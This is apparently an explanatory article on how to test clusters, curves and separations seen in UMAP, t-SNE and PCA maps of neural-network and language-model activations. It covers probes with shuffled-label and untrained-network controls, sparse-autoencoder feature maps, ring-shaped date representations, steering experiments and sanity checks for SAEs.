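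The method can also choose the perplexity that gives the best combination of precision and recall, which was 606 for the brain fibres. If researchers choose the perplexity that best matches the labels, they cannot treat the separation on the map as independent evidence. Van der Hoorn and colleagues advise against tuning the graph to force an expected structure on data whose labels do not match its clusters.

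### Testing the labels in the full space

A researcher can test without a map whether a layer separates some classes. The simplest test is nearest-neighbour accuracy, which is the share of vectors whose label matches the majority label of their nearest neighbours in the full space, not counting the vector itself. If this accuracy is high but the colours on the map are mixed, the map has lost the separation. The researcher should first remove near-copies of the same sentence, because each copy's label would be predicted from the other copies.

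Nearest neighbours can miss a difference that lies along a single direction, as in the two clouds with centres 4 apart. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the vectors and their labels, is better suited to this case. It usually computes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a cut-off. After training on a thousand vectors, even a probe that uses only a vector's position along the line between the two class averages would correctly classify about 97% of new vectors from the two clouds.

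The probe's accuracy must be measured on held-out vectors, which were not used to train it. A flat boundary in 768 dimensions can almost always divide a thousand vectors into any two groups, even randomly chosen ones. The chance of a perfect division falls to one half only at about 1,540 vectors, twice the number of adjustable weights. A probe trained on a thousand vectors can therefore score 100% on those vectors even if the layer contains no information about the labels.

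Shuffling the labels shows what accuracy to expect by chance. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels among the inputs, retrains and retests the probe, and repeats this many times. If the real labels give a higher accuracy than all of 99 shuffles, the probability of such a result by chance is at most 1%. The comparison also accounts for unequal classes, because if 90% of the sentences are about sport, a probe that always predicts "sport" is about 90% accurate on both real and shuffled labels. When the data contain near-copies that cannot be removed, all copies of a sentence should get the same shuffled label. If accuracy on the shuffled labels is still well above chance, the probe can succeed by matching copies, and its accuracy on the real labels is inflated too.

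The raw pixels of MNIST would easily pass a test against shuffled labels, although no network has processed them. To test what training contributed, the researcher needs an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. The researcher gives both networks the same inputs, applies the same probe or neighbour score, and compares the results, preferably over several sets of random weights. In Rauber and colleagues' perceptron, training raised the neighbourhood hit by 15 points on MNIST and by 46 on the house numbers, and only these gains can count as evidence of learning. Language models need this control too, because an untrained model's activations still carry some information about which words a sentence contains, which may be enough to identify the sentence's topic.

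A probe can fail even when the information is present. On the nested spheres, no flat boundary can separate an inner sphere from an outer one, but a nearest-neighbour classifier could do so easily. A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, would also succeed, but it can do more of the separating itself, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of how the layer arranges the classes.

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information in a form that a simple classifier can extract, but not that the network uses this information. A probe for background brightness would probably work well on the house-number networks, since their maps separated dark digits from light ones, but the networks' task was to name the digit. Their answers might depend on the brightness signal, or later layers might not use it, and the probe's accuracy would be the same in both cases. To find out which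 is true, a researcher must intervene by changing the activations and observing whether the output changes.

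## Testing clusters and curves in maps of language models

In many recent maps of language models, each dot represents a direction that a sparse autoencoder has learned in the full activation space, rather than an input. Readers look for families of related concepts among the clusters. Other maps show activation vectors arranged in rings and spirals. Researchers have tested some of these patterns in the full space, and for a few they have changed the activations and measured the effect on the model's answers.

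### Maps of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites each activation vector **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₘ**d**ₘ.

The directions **d**, called decoder vectors, have as many coordinates as **x** and are the same for every input, while the weights *f* change with the input. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides plus a penalty for weights that are not zero, so only a few features are active, or "fire", on any one token. One SAE for Gemma-2-2b, a small language model whose vectors have 2,304 coordinates, has about 16,000 features, of which 41 fire on an average token. To name a feature, a person or another language model reads the texts on which the feature fires most strongly and looks for what they have in common.

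Researchers map these directions because 16,000 are too many to examine one by one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal ideation in text, scales each decoder vector to length one and runs UMAP on the vectors to see whether features on similar psychological topics lie close together. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) cite two earlier reports in which UMAP maps placed related features close together.

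In one of the most accessible examples, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues at Google (2025) used UMAP to map 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. They coloured the dots by hierarchical clustering and had a language model label each cluster. They observed that many of the features deal with programming, which probably reflects the training data. Counting the labels would test that claim better than looking at the map, because a region's area on a UMAP map is a poor guide to how many features it holds.

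### Clustering before or after the map

Hussein and colleagues do not state whether their clustering algorithm grouped the decoder vectors or the dots on the map. Grouping the dots would make the colours match the clumps whatever the data looked like, so a match is informative only if the algorithm grouped the vectors. It would then show that the clustering and the map produced similar groups from the full space.

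The same choice arises with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and labels all other points as noise. If HDBSCAN is run after UMAP, it measures the density of the dots on the map, which UMAP has altered. It could therefore report clusters where UMAP has drawn dense patches from a single round Gaussian. Running HDBSCAN on the decoder vectors avoids this problem. But if a researcher then maps only the clustered features, the features between clusters are missing, and the map will show gaps that the full set may not have.

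In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is usually within about 0.02 of zero. Among 16,384 random directions, each one's nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of only about 0.08. UMAP would still give that neighbour a link of weight 1, the same as for two nearly identical features. The map therefore cannot show how similar neighbouring features are, but a researcher can calculate their cosines and check whether they are well above the 0.08 expected for random directions.

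Some sets of features produce no clusters. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) trained SAEs on two models of single-cell data and found that UMAP maps of the decoder vectors were structureless clouds. The paper attributes this to the vectors being almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0007 over all pairs. That average is weak evidence against small clusters, which barely affect it. If 16,384 features formed 1,024 groups of 16, with a cosine of 0.5 within groups and 0 between them, the average would be about 0.0005. Measuring each vector's similarity to its nearest few neighbours would reveal such groups.

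The paper then switched to a different display, which connects features that fire together but shows only the connections within each module, or group of features. Without connections between modules, the layout pulls each module together and leaves the modules apart. The drawing rule therefore produces the visible separation, which adds no evidence that the modules are distinct.

### A display based on overlapping balls

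In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues object to UMAP maps of features altogether, arguing that reducing thousands of dimensions to two can separate similar features and put dissimilar ones side by side. They also doubt the value of showing every feature at once, since many are of low quality or respond to several unrelated concepts. Their tool instead starts from a list of concepts, such as foods and animals, and retrieves the features whose written explanations resemble them.

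Next to a UMAP map, the tool shows a network built by an algorithm called ball mapper:

1. Choose a radius.
2. Pick some features as centres, so that balls of this radius around them cover all the features.
3. Draw each ball as a node.
4. Link two nodes if their balls have a feature in common.

These steps use distances in the full space, so every feature in a ball is within the chosen radius of its centre. The features in a ball may still differ from one another. If the radius is a cosine distance of 0.3, two features on opposite sides of the centre can be perpendicular. The network is also drawn in two dimensions, so only its links are informative, not the distances between its nodes.

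Yan and colleagues offer only examples as evidence that ball mapper displays features better than UMAP. In one, two features about music albums are nearest neighbours in the full space, but UMAP separates them, while ball mapper puts them in the same node. This shows that UMAP can misplace neighbours, but not how often either display does so. Yan and colleagues report no distortion score or user study. They could have counted how many of each feature's true neighbours appear next to it in each display.

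Another example treats a chain of overlapping balls from computer science to mathematics as a sign of how the model relates the two fields. In a dense set of features, chains may connect almost any two topics, so the length of this chain needs to be compared with the lengths of chains between unrelated topics. The tool shrinks the balls until no node has more than a set number of features, five by default. Smaller balls overlap less, so this setting may have produced some of the many small clusters that Yan and colleagues saw in the middle layers.

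### Three claims about GPT-2 and LLaMa

The maps of GPT-2 and LLaMa by Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* support three main claims, which rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence given | Test without a map |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors at the first position are very long | Average lengths in the full space | None needed |
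| Attention and feed-forward outputs lie apart | PCA of averaged vectors, UMAP of single vectors | Classify outputs from blocks not used in training |
| GPT-2's positions form a helix | PCA of averaged vectors | Compare similarity at different separations |

The first claim does not depend on a map, because the team measured the vectors' lengths and then fed each token in the vocabulary to the model on its own. In LLaMa, the vast majority of tokens gave a very long vector in the first position, so the effect is not limited to the special marker that normally opens a text.

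The PCA maps used for the second claim show averages over 128 texts for GPT-2 and 64 for LLaMa, and averaging makes groups look more distinct than they are. Suppose the two kinds of output have centres 1 apart along some direction and a standard deviation of 2. A cut-off halfway between the centres would classify 60% of single vectors correctly. After averaging over 128 independent texts, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.18, and the same cut-off would classify 99.8% of the averages correctly. The UMAP maps used 500,000 single vectors and also showed a split, so averaging does not fully explain it. But the team did not measure the split in the full space.

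A probe could do so, but testing it only on new texts would be too easy. The GPT-2 maps show attention and feed-forward outputs from seven blocks, which makes 14 sets. If each set forms its own tight group, a flat boundary in hundreds of dimensions can separate any seven groups from the other seven, so the probe would succeed even if attention outputs from different blocks had nothing in common. A better test is to train the probe on five blocks and see whether it can tell attention from feed-forward outputs in the other two. Anyone repeating the work should also check the model's size, because the paper names GPT-2 Large but numbers the blocks from 0 to 11, which fits the smallest GPT-2.

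The helix claim is about the vectors GPT-2 adds to each token to mark its position. The model stores these vectors in a table, so a researcher can examine them without running the model on any text. The maps plot all 15 pairs of the first six principal components, and every pair shows a clear wavy pattern. The team chose PCA here because UMAP does not preserve geometric shapes.

Waves in PCA plots do not prove that the vectors form a helix, however. A random walk in many dimensions also has principal components close to cosine waves, although its only structure is that each step starts where the last one ended. Comparing vectors at different separations can distinguish the two. Similarity tends to keep falling with separation in a random walk, while in a helix with wide enough coils it falls over half a turn and rises again as the turn is completed.

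### Do features that fire together lie together?

Li and colleagues tested a map's apparent clusters in the full space by checking whether features that tend to fire in the same documents also have similar decoder vectors. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b, split them into blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features of a layer-12 SAE fired in each block.

Li and colleagues measured how strongly two features tend to fire together with the phi coefficient, which is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always fire together. Suppose each of two features fires in 100 out of 1,000 blocks. By chance they would share about 10 blocks. If they share 50, the phi coefficient is about 0.44. Li and colleagues grouped the features by these coefficients, without using the decoder vectors, and called the groups "lobes". When they divided the features into two lobes, one was active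 mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. A t-SNE map, used only for illustration, showed the lobes in different regions.

They tested the link between lobes and geometry in two ways:

- They clustered the decoder vectors by cosine similarity and measured how well these clusters matched the lobes. The match was 954 standard deviations above the average for randomly shuffled cluster labels.
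- They trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector and tested it on the 20% of features held out from training. It beat classifiers trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

Chance can't explain results so many standard deviations above it, but the link could still be weak. With 16,384 features, a correlation of 0.1 would be about 13 standard deviations above chance but explain only 1% of the variance. The tests also do not show gaps between the lobes. If features ranged smoothly from code to ordinary prose, a clustering algorithm told to find two groups would still divide them, and both tests would still succeed. The evidence supports the claim that features used together tend to point in similar directions, which is weaker than the claim that they form separate clusters.

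The same team found that irrelevant properties can hide the structure a researcher is looking for. In the earliest layer, the main direction of difference between word pairs such as Austria and Vienna mostly reflected word length. A smooth gradient on a map of words may also reflect an irrelevant property, so it helps to colour the dots by word length and frequency before looking for meaning.

### Finding clusters without a map

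Doimo, Serra and colleagues, in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, looked directly for gaps between clusters. They took 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects and recorded the vector of each prompt's last token. They then measured the distance from each vector to its sixteenth-nearest neighbour. A short distance means that the vectors are dense there. They defined a cluster as a peak in this density, and counted two peaks as separate only if the density between them was lower by more than sampling error would explain.

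This method needs no two-dimensional layout, and the researcher doesn't have to choose the number of clusters. But it has to estimate the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the vectors vary locally, because density depends on volume. In 16 dimensions, a 10% error in the distance changes the estimated density by a factor of about 4.6. Doimo and colleagues cite work that found such estimates reliable up to about 15 to 20 dimensions. The intrinsic dimension of their layers ranged from 4 to 22, so most but not all layers were within that limit.

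Doimo and colleagues compared the clusters with the questions' subjects using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. When the prompt contained only the question, the index stayed below 0.27. With five worked examples before the question, it reached 0.82 in an early layer of Llama3-8b, where more than 80% of the points in 75 of the 77 clusters came from a single subject. They concluded that examples help the model to organise questions by meaning.

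The clusters are probably real, but repeated text in the prompts could explain them more simply than a representation of the subject in the model. The examples in the prompts came from a set with only five per subject. If each question was preceded by examples from its own subject, as is usual with this benchmark, all the questions on a subject shared the same five examples. Most of the text in their prompts was then identical, which could be enough to make their vectors similar. Using different examples for each question would separate the two explanations.

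Llama3-8b reached similar accuracy whether it was fine-tuned or given five examples, but its late layers clustered differently. After fine-tuning, the clusters partly matched the answers A, B, C and D, with an index of about 0.25. With five examples, the index stayed below 0.05, and a single cluster held 70% of the points. A reader of the maps might have wrongly concluded that only the fine-tuned model had worked out the answers.

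### Rings of dates

Curves are also difficult because an SAE can break one curve into many features. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a curve that represents temperature in a language model. One feature fires at the cold end, another at the hot end, and others cover parts in between. These features are separate dots on a feature map, and UMAP may not place them in order. Goodfire groups features by statistical links between their firing patterns, then examines the activations in the space that each group spans. This method recovered several curves in Llama 3.1 8B.

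Calendar terms are the best-known case. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, with December next to January. PCA doesn't use labels, so if a PCA map shows the seven weekdays around a ring in calendar order, the order is evidence that the model represents them in a circle. There are 360 ways to arrange seven points around a ring, not counting rotations and reflections, so a random arrangement would be correct about once in 360 tries. But a researcher who looks at 15 pairs of components in each of 32 layers has seen 480 maps, and finding one correct ring among them by chance would be unsurprising.

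Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare a circle with other shapes. Their method starts with a hypothesis about the distances between labels. If dates form a circle, 1 January should be at distance 2 from 1 July, about 1.4 from 1 April and almost 0 from 31 December. If they form a line, 1 January and 31 December should be farthest apart. The method finds the linear projection that best reproduces these distances, then calculates the projection's stress on vectors not used for fitting.

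The models read short texts about three people's birthdays or other events and answered a question about them. When the question was about the order of dates, a circle had the lowest stress in all five instruction-tuned models. When the question was who was born in a certain season, the same information formed clusters. A single map could therefore have shown either shape, depending on the prompt.

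Held-out vectors are as essential here as for a probe. Tiblias and colleagues also tried random labels on a task about durations. With random labels, the negative logarithm of the stress (higher is better) fell from 2.17 to 0.47 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. If the logarithm is natural, the stress rose from about 0.11 to 0.63.

Neither control fully establishes a ring. Suppose the model represents each month by its own direction, with all twelve equally far apart. A linear projection could then arrange the months in a circle in any order, and new sentences about the same months would land in the right places. Random labels would still do badly, because they give different positions to sentences about the same month. Two other tests would expose the problem:

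- Fit the projection to ten months and see where the other two land. In a real ring, they should fall into their own gaps. If every month has a separate direction, they should land near the middle.
- Give each month another month's place on the circle, in the same way for every sentence. If the scrambled calendar fits as well as the real one, the order came from the method.

The comparison with clusters is also unequal, because Tiblias and colleagues used three dimensions, where at most four clusters can be equally far apart. That is enough for seasons but not for months or dates. They report similar results with more dimensions, which makes this less of a concern, but a test with months left out would be more direct.

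### Changing the activations

To test whether the models use these shapes, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the vectors at the date token and measured how often Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still answered correctly. Noise in the two dimensions that the method had identified, out of 3,072, lowered accuracy. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

The experiment is good evidence that the model needs information from those two dimensions, but it does not show that the circular shape matters, because noise would also disrupt twelve separate clusters. The random subspaces are a weak control. A random pair of dimensions contains on average less than 0.1% of any given direction, so noise there barely affects anything the model uses. A stricter control would add the same amount of noise to two dimensions that carry another property of the sentence, such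 as the action it describes.

Steering tests a curve more directly than noise does. The researcher moves an activation to another point on the curve and checks whether the model behaves as if the input had changed accordingly. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) does this for the release years of songs, films and books. It takes 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, and steers the vector at the last token of each title towards every year from 1950 to 2020. It then measures the probability that the model names a year within two years of the target. Steering influenced the dates the model gave, but its success depended heavily on the target year and the layer.

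The target range covers five years out of 71, so a model that picked years at random would hit it about 7% of the time. Besides beating this baseline, the researcher has to show that the curve matters. If a straight line between two years works as well as the curve, the experiment hasn't shown that the shape plays a role.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the weekday circle with a design that makes this kind of comparison. In prompts that mention a clock time, it steers the vector at the weekday token in three ways:

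- along the ring, towards the next or previous day
- off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early hours
- in a random direction

At each layer, the second and third changes have the same length as the first, because otherwise a larger effect might only reflect a larger change. The outcome is the average hour the model predicts. The weekday token's vectors clearly encode more than the day, because their first principal component accounted for 19.5% of the variance, and 99% of that was variation between hours. A plot of the same vectors averaged by weekday would not show this variation.

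### An order of checks

These cases suggest checking any pattern on a map with the tests that take the least work first. Suppose a map of a thousand sentences shows a tight clump of 40, most of them about law.

1. Restate the pattern as a claim about the full space. "There is a legal cluster" could mean that legal sentences have mostly legal neighbours, or that a gap surrounds them, or that one direction separates them from the rest. Each version needs a different measurement.
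2. Measure it there. For the first version, find the 15 nearest neighbours of each of the 40 vectors and calculate the share that belongs to the group. If neighbours were random, the share would be about 4%.
3. Compare it with null data. The 4% figure is too low a bar, because the researcher chose these sentences for being close together on a map of neighbours. A fairer comparison is to draw a thousand points from a single Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, map them in the same way, pick the tightest clump of 40 and measure its share.
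4. Repeat the measurement on held-out inputs. The researcher should now define the group by its content, collect new legal sentences from different sources and leave out near-copies. If the first clump came from one document's style or from a shared prompt, the new sentences will not form a group.
5. Intervene. Add the difference between the average legal vector and the average of the others to the vectors of unrelated sentences, and see whether the model's output becomes more legal. For comparison, add the difference for another topic, scaled to the same length.

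The order of the tests matters because the later ones are hard to interpret without the earlier ones. A large enough change to an activation will nearly always alter the output, so intervening on a cluster that failed the third test may change the output for reasons unrelated to the cluster. A cluster can also pass the first four tests and fail the fifth if the network does not use the information the cluster reflects.

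### SAEs with random directions

Maps of features need one more comparison, because the dots come from the SAE and not directly from the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first trained SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions. In the simpler version of the data, one common type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions. In a more realistic version, where some directions appeared far more often than others, three of the four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. An SAE can therefore describe activations well using directions that were not used to produce them.

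The true directions in this experiment were random, so a correct map of them would have no clusters. Mapping the features the SAE learns from such data would show whether training itself creates clusters.

The team then trained SAEs on real language models, with some parts of the SAEs required to stay random. In one version, the decoder vectors never changed. In another, called soft-frozen, each decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives typical results for Gemma-2-2b. The reconstruction scores come from one type of SAE and the other scores from another.

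| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 0.90 | 0.88 | – |
| Success at changing one fact and not others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 |

The soft-frozen features did almost as well as the fully trained ones, and many had convincing descriptions, such as words that express kindness. A map region whose labels all concern one topic is therefore not strong evidence that the SAE has found the model's own concepts. A successful intervention doesn't establish this either, since editing facts worked just as well through soft-frozen features as through fully trained ones.

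Soft-frozen SAEs can learn more than the word "random" implies. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a learned part of length 0.6. If two features share the same learned part and their starting directions are unrelated, their cosine similarity is about 0.36, far above the 0.02 typical of random directions. A soft-frozen SAE could therefore contain real clusters. The fully frozen decoder is a purer baseline, and it did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the usual measures, not as a verdict on SAEs.

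A cluster of features can be real in the full space without being a unit that the language model uses. Its decoder vectors may be similar because the SAE split one direction into several, or because the features fire on similar texts. To test a cluster of legal features, a researcher could remove its contribution from the activations and compare how much worse the model gets at legal questions and at other questions. Repeating the test with legal features from a soft-frozen SAE would show how much of the effect depends on the directions that full training found.
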